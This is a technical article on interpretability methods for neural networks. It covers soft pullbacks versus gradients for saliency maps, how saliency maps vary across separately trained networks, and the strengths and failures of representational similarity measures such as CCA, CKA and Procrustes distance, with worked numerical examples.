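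In the edge example, the soft pullback is (0.95, 0.51) at (1, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.49) at (1, −0.01), so the lower half of the edge no longer disappears. A similar softening applies to max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations. If two activations are 1 and 0.99, the gradient assigns the whole signal to the first, while the softened version with a temperature of 0.3 splits it 51 to 49.

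PullbackAscent uses the method to change the image step by step. It computes the soft pullback for a chosen class, scales it to length 1, adds 20 times the result to the image, and repeats from the new image. After five steps, the difference between the final image and the original is the explanation. Ordinary gradient ascent works the same way with the gradient, but its changes usually look like noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues show PullbackAscent producing sharp structures that resemble the target class.

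### Results on ImageNet

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with three pretrained networks. ResNet50 and VGG are convolutional networks with ReLU units. PVT is a transformer, which mixes information between parts of an image using attention weights computed from the image itself. For each network, they replaced the gradient with the soft pullback in four procedures (a single map, ascent, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad) and scored the results on five measures. Of the 60 resulting comparisons, the soft pullback did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive at the 95% level.

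The clearest gains were on Infidelity. This metric is the squared error in the map's prediction of how the class score changes when random values replace square patches of the image. With a single backward pass, mean Infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0 on ResNet50 and from 100.1 to 16.3 on VGG, but only from 8.9 to 6.3 on PVT. Pullbacks also did better in all 12 comparisons on Focus, which measures how much of the map falls on the parts of a mosaic that show the target class.

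The soft pullback can have a lower Infidelity than the gradient even where the gradient is correct, because the gradient is exact for small enough changes and Infidelity uses large ones. In the edge example at (1, −0.01), raising x₂ by 1 raises the output by 0.99, and lowering it by 1 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient predicts no change in either case, so its mean squared error is 0.49. The soft pullback predicts a rise of 0.49 in the first case and a fall of 0.49 in the second. Both predictions are wrong, but its mean squared error is about half the gradient's. For a change of less than 0.01, the gradient would be exactly right and the soft pullback wrong.

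The result also depends on how soft the gates are. On ResNet50, a temperature of 0.3 raised the single-pass Infidelity to 25.5, while a temperature of 1 gave 6.6. At a very high temperature, every gate would be close to one half and W(x) would be almost the same matrix for every image, so the map would depend on the class but not on the image.

The soft gate also doesn't simply reproduce what SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad with ordinary gradients still had a mean Infidelity of 66.9 on ResNet50, a large enough gap from the soft gate's score to doubt that local averaging explains the whole improvement. The comparison is imperfect, because input noise moves many units together while the soft gate treats each unit separately, and SmoothGrad's score also depends on how much noise it adds.

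The gains were less consistent on PVT. Judging by the intervals, 13 of the 20 results improved, four got worse and three were inconclusive, though the paper's text counts five as worse and two as inconclusive. The single-pass maps were also slightly less stable than the gradients under small changes to the input. On PVT the method mainly ignores how the attention weights depend on the image, so these results are not direct evidence about noise from ReLU gates.

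### Do altered backward rules show the network or the image?

Several older methods also changed the backward pass to get cleaner pictures, and some turned out to be misleading. Guided backpropagation lets a signal back through an active ReLU unit only if the signal is positive, and its maps often show crisp outlines of objects. Srinivas and Fleuret report that by 2019 researchers had found that some saliency methods partly reconstruct the input image and some are insensitive to randomizing the network's weights. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods with altered backward rules often give nearly identical pictures after randomization, even though the network's decisions change drastically. *Local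 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists this as the typical failure of altered rules.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) trace the problem to convergence, in which backward signals that start from different outputs grow more alike as they pass down through the layers. Convergence happens easily under rules that keep only positive contributions. Suppose each layer turns a backward signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at right angles, with a cosine of 0. After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8, and after three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997. By then the map hardly depends on which class we chose to explain. Sixt and colleagues find that convergence can occur only when a method modifies backpropagation, so it does not affect the plain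 gradient.

Semantic pullbacks keep negative weights and negative signals, so they are less prone to convergence than guided backpropagation. The Focus results also suggest that the maps depend on the class. But the study's six measures do not include weight randomization, the test that earlier methods failed.

The sixth measure, Random Logit, addresses part of the concern by correlating the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen other class. A lower score is better. PullbackAscent did worse than gradient ascent on all three networks, scoring 0.212 against 0.002 on ResNet50. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń suggest that different classes share visual features, and that PullbackAscent reshapes structures already in the image to fit the chosen class. If so, two maps for the same image would overlap even if each were specific to its class.

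This explanation is plausible, but a method that only amplified the edges in the image would also get a high score. On ResNet50 the score rose from 0.006 after one step to 0.152 after two and 0.219 after ten, which fits both explanations. Running the same ascent on a network with random weights could help distinguish them. If the structures remained, they would come from the image or the architecture, not from learned features.

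The single-pass scores look better than they should. Soft pullbacks scored 0.062 on ResNet50, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The paper defines the score as an absolute correlation, but values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.062 can't have a standard deviation above 0.24. The averages therefore seem to include negative correlations that cancel positive ones. The two maps for a typical image may have been strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

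### What the pictures suggest about shared features

For target classes such as "mosque" and "mud turtle", PullbackAscent produced recognizable structures in all three architectures. We would expect such pictures if noisy gates hide similar features in different networks. However, some resemblance is likely anyway, because the three networks learned the same ImageNet classes and comparisons of their explanations start from the same images. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not measure how similar the maps were between networks, compare hidden activations, or match individual features.

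The 2025 version went further, speculating that softened pullbacks point roughly in the direction of the gradients of a simpler model, which the network learns implicitly during training and which largely determines its decisions. This model's output is a weighted sum over routes through the network, and the routes through strongly active units matter most. The later version discusses this idea in an appendix and leaves a systematic investigation to future work. Neither version tests whether different networks, if they contain such models, contain the same one.

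Comparing soft pullbacks between networks would also be a problem because, unlike gradients, they can differ even when the networks compute exactly the same function. As described earlier, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the output and the gradient unchanged, but it changes the soft gate, which depends on the size of z. Doing this to the second unit in the edge example changes its sum at (1, −0.01) from −0.01 to −1, and the second entry of the soft pullback drops from 0.49 to 0.05. Batch normalization may limit this in practice by keeping the sums on a similar scale, but its learned scale factors can stretch them again.

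## How much saliency maps differ between separately trained networks

The experiments described so far altered networks on purpose or tested what causes noisy maps. Other researchers have measured how much maps differ between networks trained in the ordinary way. They train one architecture many times with different random choices, keep the networks that perform about equally well, and compare their maps.

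### Equally good networks

Researchers call a group of equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the loss of model f on held-out data and L* is the lowest loss of any model in the class, the set is

R_ε = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}.

If the loss is the error rate, ε = 0.01, and the best model reaches 87% accuracy, then every model with at least 86% accuracy qualifies. Nobody can list all of these networks, so researchers train a finite number and keep the ones that qualify.

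Researchers usually choose the tolerance ε themselves, but Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) derive it from a statistical test in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each network on medical images, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best of their group, although accuracies within one group differed by up to 16%. On small test sets, a tolerance of one percentage point can therefore exclude networks that are just as good.

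### Scoring the agreement between two maps

Three common scores measure how similar two saliency maps are. The cosine, used earlier for gradients, measures the angle between the two maps. Rank correlation compares only the order of the inputs, from most to least important. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that the two maps have in common.

These scores can contradict each other. Suppose two networks give five inputs the scores

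(10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2).

The cosine is 0.999 because the first input dominates both maps. The other four inputs are in reverse order, so Spearman's rank correlation is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 0.5. The maps (10, 2, 1) and (3, 2.9, 2.8) rank their inputs in the same order, so their rank correlation and top-2 overlap are both 1, but their cosine is only 0.75.

Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random selections of 10% of the inputs share 10% of their members on average, so an overlap of 0.1 at that threshold is no better than chance.

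### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units. For each source they trained a pool of 100 networks in which only that source varied, and in a fourth pool all three varied. They repeated this for four batch sizes and five datasets. They used networks with two hidden layers for the three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and a 20-layer residual network for the two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

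They computed maps with four methods:

- the plain input gradient;
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one;
- occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in output;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward and divides it among the units of each layer.

They compared two networks' saliency maps for an input only if both networks predicted the same class. They scored each pair of maps by how much the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of input features overlapped.

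Saliency maps generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights, about as little as when all three sources varied. Changing only the data order or only the dropout left the maps more alike. The pattern was similar for all four methods and all thresholds, but weaker on the two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues graph the overlaps but don't tabulate them, so the main result is the comparison between sources.

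Networks in a larger Rashomon set did not necessarily disagree more. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks qualified for the set, but the ones that qualified disagreed more in their predictions and saliency maps. On the image data, overlap hardly changed as the tolerance rose from 0.001 to 0.03.

The linear model from earlier may help explain why starting weights matter so much. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, training never changes the difference w₂ − w₁, so the final gradient depends on the starting weights but not on the order of the data.

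Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove this leftover difference. Apicella and colleagues used the same decay setting throughout, but their learning rate was 100 times higher for images. In a linear model trained with a constant learning rate and batches of 32, their settings would remove less than 2% of the difference over a run on the spoken letters and nearly all of it over a run on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why starting weights mattered less for images, although residual networks are far from linear.

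Apicella and colleagues also suggest that convolutional networks may learn partly shared features, among other explanations. Another is that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% of inputs is about 307 values. But the average overlap expected by chance is 10% for any number of inputs, so this would not raise the average. They note that they can't determine the cause because the tabular and image experiments used different architectures. They also caution that low agreement between maps does not prove that two networks have different causal mechanisms.

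### Two earlier studies

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, varied only the starting weights. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 recurrent networks on news articles, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. These networks had nearly the same outputs, with an average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the maps only on inputs where both networks predicted the same class.

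The maps differed widely in nearly all cases when measured by top-k overlap, but the gradient-based maps on the simpler tabular datasets looked much more alike when measured by Euclidean distance. One likely reason is that the study differentiated the softmax probabilities, and these gradients shrink towards zero as a prediction becomes confident. Two tiny gradients are close together even if they point in different directions. However, using probabilities rules out the logit shift described earlier.

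Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a different kind of score. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a map alone which of two networks it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

C = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. They varied the random seed, the data order and the dropout rate, and computed most maps with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to the output.

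On MNIST digits, consistency was 0.07 for a network with two hidden layers and 0 for an 18-layer residual network. It was 0.94 for a support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem has no separate local optima. For a large network that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, it was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients.

These numbers measure how easily a classifier can tell the maps apart, not how different the maps are. Suppose two networks' maps are identical except that one pixel always scores 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second. A classifier could separate them perfectly, so the consistency would be 0, even though the cosine might be almost 1. Conversely, two networks could highlight different pixels in every image but highlight any given pixel equally often across all images. The classifier might then do no better than guessing, and the consistency would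 be 1.

### What these comparisons don't control for

Some of the disagreement between maps may come from the explanation method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagree about the same model. Using one method for both networks avoids this, but two other problems remain.

One source of disagreement is sampling noise, since methods such as SHAP rely on random samples and can give different maps for the same network. Müller and colleagues tested for this by computing each sampled explanation ten times. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance between repeats for one version of SHAP fell from above 80,000 with 25 samples to 0.21 with 125. They used 300 samples to compare networks. The plain gradient involves no sampling, so the differences between its maps must have another source.

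The other problem is that saliency maps can depend on how networks behave off the data manifold, and using several methods does not solve it. The earlier networks f_A = x₁ and f_B = −9x₁ + 10x₂ have the same output whenever x₁ = x₂. At the input (1, 1), the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, occlusion with zeros, and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation all give (1, 0) for f_A and (−9, 10) for f_B. All four methods show the same difference between the networks, but it reflects only their behaviour on inputs where x₁ ≠ x₂, which never occur.

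Watson and colleagues used quality checks to try to rule out the explanation method as the cause of the inconsistency. One check was infidelity, the measure of prediction error used to test soft pullbacks. It correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4), and they concluded that the inconsistency came from the networks. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a faithful map can still describe off-manifold behaviour. In the linear example, both gradients predict every change in output exactly, so both have an infidelity of zero.

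They also compared the hidden activations of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds. The final layers were very similar but the convolutional layers were not, which they took as a sign that the networks had learned different features. This evidence is more direct because it doesn't rely on derivatives, but it doesn't show that the differences in the hidden layers caused the differences in the maps.

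These three studies show that maps vary a lot between training runs. They don't show how much of the variation reflects a change in what the networks use, because none of them restricted the gradients to on-manifold directions, as Anders and colleagues did, or tested the effect on one network of removing the pixels that the other's map marks as important, as Heo and colleagues did.

### Similarity scores built on gradients

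Some researchers use gradients to measure how similar two networks are, assuming that similar networks have similar gradients. The most direct score is the average cosine between their saliency maps, usually after taking absolute values. For f_A and f_B, the absolute maps are (1, 0) and (9, 10), with a cosine of 0.67. Without absolute values the cosine is −0.67, so discarding the signs hides that the two networks respond in opposite directions when x₁ alone changes.

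Another approach compares networks using adversarial examples. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) creates these examples for each of two networks, tests them on the other, and takes the logarithm of the percentage that succeed. If every attack transfers, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. The average among 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to about 15% of attacks succeeding. Changing the starting weights or training settings affected the score less than changing the architecture.

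Whether an attack transfers also depends on how the networks behave off the data manifold. The fastest way to lower f_B is to step against its gradient, which raises x₁ and lowers x₂. This step increases f_A, so the attack on f_B fails against f_A even though the two networks agree on all the data. The transfer score is also harder to interpret when a network is robust, because it may resist another network's attacks simply because it resists most attacks.

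Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, use both activations and gradients to compare networks. For each pair of inputs, they multiply the dot product of the inputs' activations at a chosen layer by the dot product of the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. Two inputs therefore count as similar only if their activations are similar and the loss responds similarly to changes in those activations. This gives a table of similarities between inputs for each network, and one can compare the tables with a score such as CKA.

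Tang and colleagues take the gradient of the output with respect to the features rather than the input, so the off-manifold behaviour of the layers below does not directly affect their score. The score depends on both the features and how the readout uses them.

The experiment used 33 residual networks, 11 for each of three image datasets. Scores from activations alone were high for networks trained on the same dataset, but hard to interpret for networks trained on different datasets. The combined score ranked the pairs of datasets as expected, with CIFAR-10 closer to CIFAR-100 than to a dataset of house numbers. This suggests that the score captures how related two tasks are, but the experiment did not test whether individual features match.

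### Do robust networks resemble each other more?

Robust training removes much of the off-manifold gradient, so it might make separately trained networks more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues proposed in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) that robust networks learn similar representations even when their architectures differ. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using four measures of representational similarity on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10.

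On the full ImageNet, activations in the last hidden layer became more similar as robustness increased, by all four measures. On the other two datasets, only one measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours, showed a significant relationship.

Klabunde and colleagues also repeated the comparison with inverted images. To make each one, they changed a photograph by gradient descent until a network's activations nearly matched those for a target photograph of a different class. They then gave the resulting image to a second network, which should respond as it would to the target if both networks rely on the same properties of the input. On this test, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets.

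The inverted images of standard networks looked almost the same as the starting photographs, while those of robust networks contained recognizable parts of the target. The linear example shows how this can happen if we treat each network's output as its representation and start from (−1, −1) with (1, 1) as the target. Gradient descent on f_B needs only a small off-manifold step, to about (−1.10, −0.89), to raise the output from −1 to 1. At this input, f_A's output is −1.10, close to its starting value of −1. For the network with no off-manifold gradient, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the same procedure reaches the target (1, 1), where all three networks agree.

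Part of the increase in similarity on inverted images may therefore come from the loss of off-manifold gradients, without any change in the features that respond to real photographs. This would explain why similarity increased more consistently on inverted images than on ordinary ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a related result on CIFAR-10, where even networks with different architectures tended to ignore the same changes to an input after adversarial training.

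By contrast, Klabunde and colleagues found that the more robust two networks were, the less often they predicted the same class for an ordinary image. Robust networks are less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement. Dissimilar activations did not seem to be the cause, because by three of the four measures, the networks' activations on ImageNet were slightly more similar for images on which their predictions differed than for images on which they matched.

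The disagreement seems to come largely from the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in the robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks generally agreed more often than before, and more often than standard networks, even though their accuracy fell. A single linear layer has no separate local optima, so training it on similar features should give similar results from any starting point.

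None of these tests directly compared the input gradients of robust networks. But on the two smaller datasets, the networks' responses to inverted images became more similar, while their responses to ordinary images did not consistently do so. Networks that respond more similarly to altered inputs therefore don't necessarily have more similar activations on real data.

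## Comparing activations: the similarity measures and where they fail

Comparing activations directly avoids several of the problems with gradients. Activations on realistic inputs don't depend on what a network would do off the data manifold, and a unit that only just switches on changes them very little. But the units of two layers rarely correspond one to one, and the layers may differ in size. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than 30 ways to score the similarity of two such layers. These scores often disagree because they ignore different transformations and weight the directions in a layer differently.

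A and B are the activation tables of two layers for the same N inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each column has had its mean subtracted, so adding a constant to a unit's activations makes no difference.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighted sum of the units in A and a weighted sum of the units in B that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

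ρ₁ = max over u and v of corr(Au, Bv).

It then searches for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. An invertible linear map applied to either layer doesn't change the score, because the weights u and v can compensate for it. The layers (x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) from earlier therefore score 1.

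The mean canonical correlation counts every direction equally, including those that hardly vary. Suppose two 100-dimensional layers share 10 strong directions, and the other 90 contain weak noise that is unrelated between the layers. With enough inputs, the mean is about 0.10, even though the layers agree on the directions that vary most.

Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It usually keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance and applies CCA to those. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the mean with a weighted average, Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, where

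αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨Auᵢ, aⱼ⟩|

and aⱼ is the j-th column of A. Directions that overlap more with the activations of A's units count for more. Because the weights come only from A, swapping the two layers can change the score.

### Comparing the similarities between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two layers without matching their units or directions. It calculates how similar every pair of inputs is within each layer, which gives two tables with one row and one column per input, and then correlates the tables' entries. The original version measured the similarity of two inputs with Pearson's correlation and compared the tables with Spearman's rank correlation, but RSA can also use other measures, such as distances. The choice matters because rotating a layer's activations leaves distances unchanged but can change Pearson correlations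 across its units.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. The tables are K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, and the score is the cosine between them if we read each table as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The same score can be calculated from the units:

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

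Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs closest to each input. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each layer and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both layers. If an image's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in one layer and a, b and d in the other, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The score is the average over all inputs.

### Procrustes distance

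The Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d = min over Q of ‖AQ − B‖,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. There is a direct formula for the result,

d² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖\*,

where ‖M‖\* is the sum of the singular values of M. (For a diagonal table, the singular values are the absolute values of the diagonal entries.) Researchers often scale both layers to a total size of 1 first, so that d² lies between 0 and 2.

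### One dimension stretched by 100

A simple example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose A has 100 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and B is a copy of A in which the first dimension is multiplied by 100. Dividing each table by N turns AᵀA into a diagonal table of ones, BᵀB into one with the entries 10,000, 1, …, 1, and AᵀB into one with the entries 100, 1, …, 1. So

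CKA = (100² + 99) / (√100 · √(10,000² + 99)) ≈ 10,099/100,000 ≈ 0.10.

All 100 canonical correlations are 1, because each dimension of B is a multiple of one in A. If the readout weights on B's first dimension are divided by 100, the two networks have identical outputs and gradients at every input.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 |
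| SVCCA | rotation, uniform scaling | close to 1 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | 1 |
| RSA with squared distances and Pearson's correlation | rotation, uniform scaling | about 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | about 0.10 |
| Procrustes, after scaling to size 1 | rotation, uniform scaling | d² ≈ 1.60 out of 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | rotation, uniform scaling | depends on k and the number of inputs |

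The RSA value depends on the assumption that the dimensions are independent and have the same distribution. SVCCA gives the expected answer, but it does so by comparing only the stretched dimension. That dimension accounts for just over 99% of B's variance, so SVCCA discards the other 99. Replacing them with noise would barely change the score.

### Choosing what to ignore

Both scores are correct. CCA gives 1 because it measures whether the two layers contain the same directions, which they do. CKA measures whether the layers arrange the inputs in the same way, and its score is only 0.10 because distances in B depend almost entirely on one dimension. This difference could matter in later training, since a new linear readout trained on B by gradient descent would learn to use the stretched dimension far faster than the others.

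Whether two layers count as the same depends on which transformations we allow, and Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those transformations. Rotation is usually considered harmless, but some word representations have axes that run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would destroy the meaning of those axes.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity relative to a family of predictors. They show that two layers can differ for a restricted family but be the same for a more flexible one. In the example, a predictor limited to rotations and uniform scaling can't turn A into B, but one that can use any linear map can.

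CCA is particularly appealing for questions about gradients because it ignores invertible linear maps, which a readout can undo without changing the gradient. CKA responds to some changes, such as the stretch, that cannot be detected from any gradient.

### Large directions count the most

CKA gives much more weight to high-variance directions than to low-variance ones. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one principal component of a layer changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance. For a score closely related to the Procrustes distance, the effect grows only in proportion to the variance.

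As a result, CKA can be close to 1 for networks that differ in a feature they both need. Let u, v and w be three unrelated features with variance 1, and suppose one network's layer is (4u, v) and the other's is (4u, w). Their CKA is 256/257, or 0.996, although each layer has a feature that the other lacks. Their mean canonical correlation is 0.5. If training gives one feature larger activations than another, perhaps because it is simpler or was learned earlier, CKA will mostly measure agreement on that feature, whether or not it matters most for the output.

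In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured this effect in BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last-layer activations, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the reduced layer with the original and trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the reduced and original layers exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

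CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance detected the change at about 85% of components deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an 18-layer residual network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. On average over the first and last layers, CKA reached the threshold after 99% of the components were removed. The paper's proposed measure reached it at about 90%.

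Deleting the largest component instead lowers the similarity scores sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) used artificial data in which each principal component was somewhat smaller than the one before. Removing only the first component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273 and the Procrustes score to 0.389. Removing five lowered them to 0.043 and 0.108. So CKA can be low when two layers differ in only one large direction, and high when they match in only a few large directions.

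PWCCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that had different starting weights, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. The Procrustes distance gave a result between these two. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights mostly add noise in unimportant directions, and that CCA may count those directions too heavily.

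### Moving some of the inputs

CKA also depends heavily on inputs whose activations lie far from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, work out what happens when a group of inputs moves away from the others in one copy of a layer. As the distance grows without limit, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

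ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D,

where ρ is the group's share of the inputs, m is the group's mean activation in the original, s is the average squared length of all the activations, and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. If the variances along the principal components are λᵢ, then D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

If one typical input out of 10,000 moves in the earlier layer of 100 equal dimensions, then ρ is 1/10,000, ‖m‖²/s is about 1 and D is 100. CKA therefore approaches about 0.001 as that input moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 stay where they were. But the input would have to move by about 400, almost 30 times the typical distance between two inputs in this layer, to bring CKA down to even 0.5. The single-point result is therefore a serious concern only when a layer has extreme outliers.

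When a larger group of points moves, CKA falls after a much smaller shift. Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 points in each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. The cubes stayed separate and kept their internal arrangement, but CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. They then took activations from the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted those for one class in a direction that kept them on the same side of every class boundary. CKA dropped quickly towards 0, while a single linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right both before and after the shift.

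Such a move leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the next layer gives no weight to the direction of movement, because the inputs to that layer's units stay the same. The gradient also stays the same at any input where the shift is constant in the surrounding region.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network further to bring the CKA scores between its own layers close to chosen targets while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The network's original accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.5% when they made all the layers look similar to each other and 85.4% when they made them all look dissimilar. They also made the table of scores form pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they examined one of the altered networks, they found that training had moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest, much as in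 their theory.

These networks resemble the ones trained to produce saliency maps in the shape of the number 42. Both examples show that a measurement can change a lot while behaviour hardly changes, but they don't show that ordinary training causes such changes. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic cases may never arise in many applications, and they advise the most caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained.

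The opposite error, a high CKA between networks with different features, occurs without any manipulation. In one experiment, CKA was high between the early layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and those of a network trained on random labels, which it could only memorize. It was also high between the early layers of the ordinary network and those of an untrained one. In both comparisons, the filters, the small patterns of weights that these layers apply to the image, looked drastically different. One likely reason for the high CKA is that early layers largely preserve the similarities between the images themselves, so giving two networks the same images can be enough to produce it.

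### More units than inputs

CKA scores can also be high by chance. In a layer with many more units than inputs, random activations make each input very similar to itself and almost unrelated to every other input. The tables K and L then both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so CKA is high even if the two layers have nothing to do with each other.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random layers with P₁ and P₂ units. It simplifies to

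CKA ≈ √(P₁/(P₁ + N + 1)) · √(P₂/(P₂ + N + 1)).

With 1,024 units in each layer and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 0.50. Convolutional layers can be much wider. A layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions has 200,704 units, and two random layers of this size would score 0.995 on 1,000 images. Real activations are not independent random numbers and usually vary in far fewer effective dimensions, so the inflation is normally smaller. Still, the formula shows why a high score on a few hundred images is weak evidence.

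An estimate called debiased CKA solves this problem by removing the effect of the diagonal entries. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

They also compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures, 720 in one dataset and 1,854 in the other. When they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, ordinary CKA barely changed, while debiased CKA was zero. For the correctly paired data, debiased CKA was slightly positive for brain scans and zero for magnetic recordings from outside the head. Shuffling the inputs is an equally simple check for two networks, because a score that stays the same after shuffling can't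 come from how the networks respond to particular inputs.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also corrects for recording only a sample of the neurons. The correction matters a lot for brains, but less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit in a layer.

CCA is even more vulnerable. When a layer has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, weighted sums of its units can reproduce any pattern across those inputs, so any two such layers score 1.

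### Testing the measures against known differences

To judge which measure is best, we need pairs of layers whose real difference we know. Ding and colleagues used differences in accuracy on some task for this. From each collection of layers, they chose the most accurate as a reference, then calculated how much less accurate every other layer was and how far it was from the reference by each measure. A good measure should rank the layers by distance in a similar order to their differences in accuracy, so they scored each measure by the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

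The table shows six of their comparisons. A "probe" is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations. The other rows give the accuracy of the whole network on inputs unlike its training data.

| What varied between the layers | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth, text | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components, text | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
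| Seed of the final training stage, text | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of both training stages, text | Sentences that require numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
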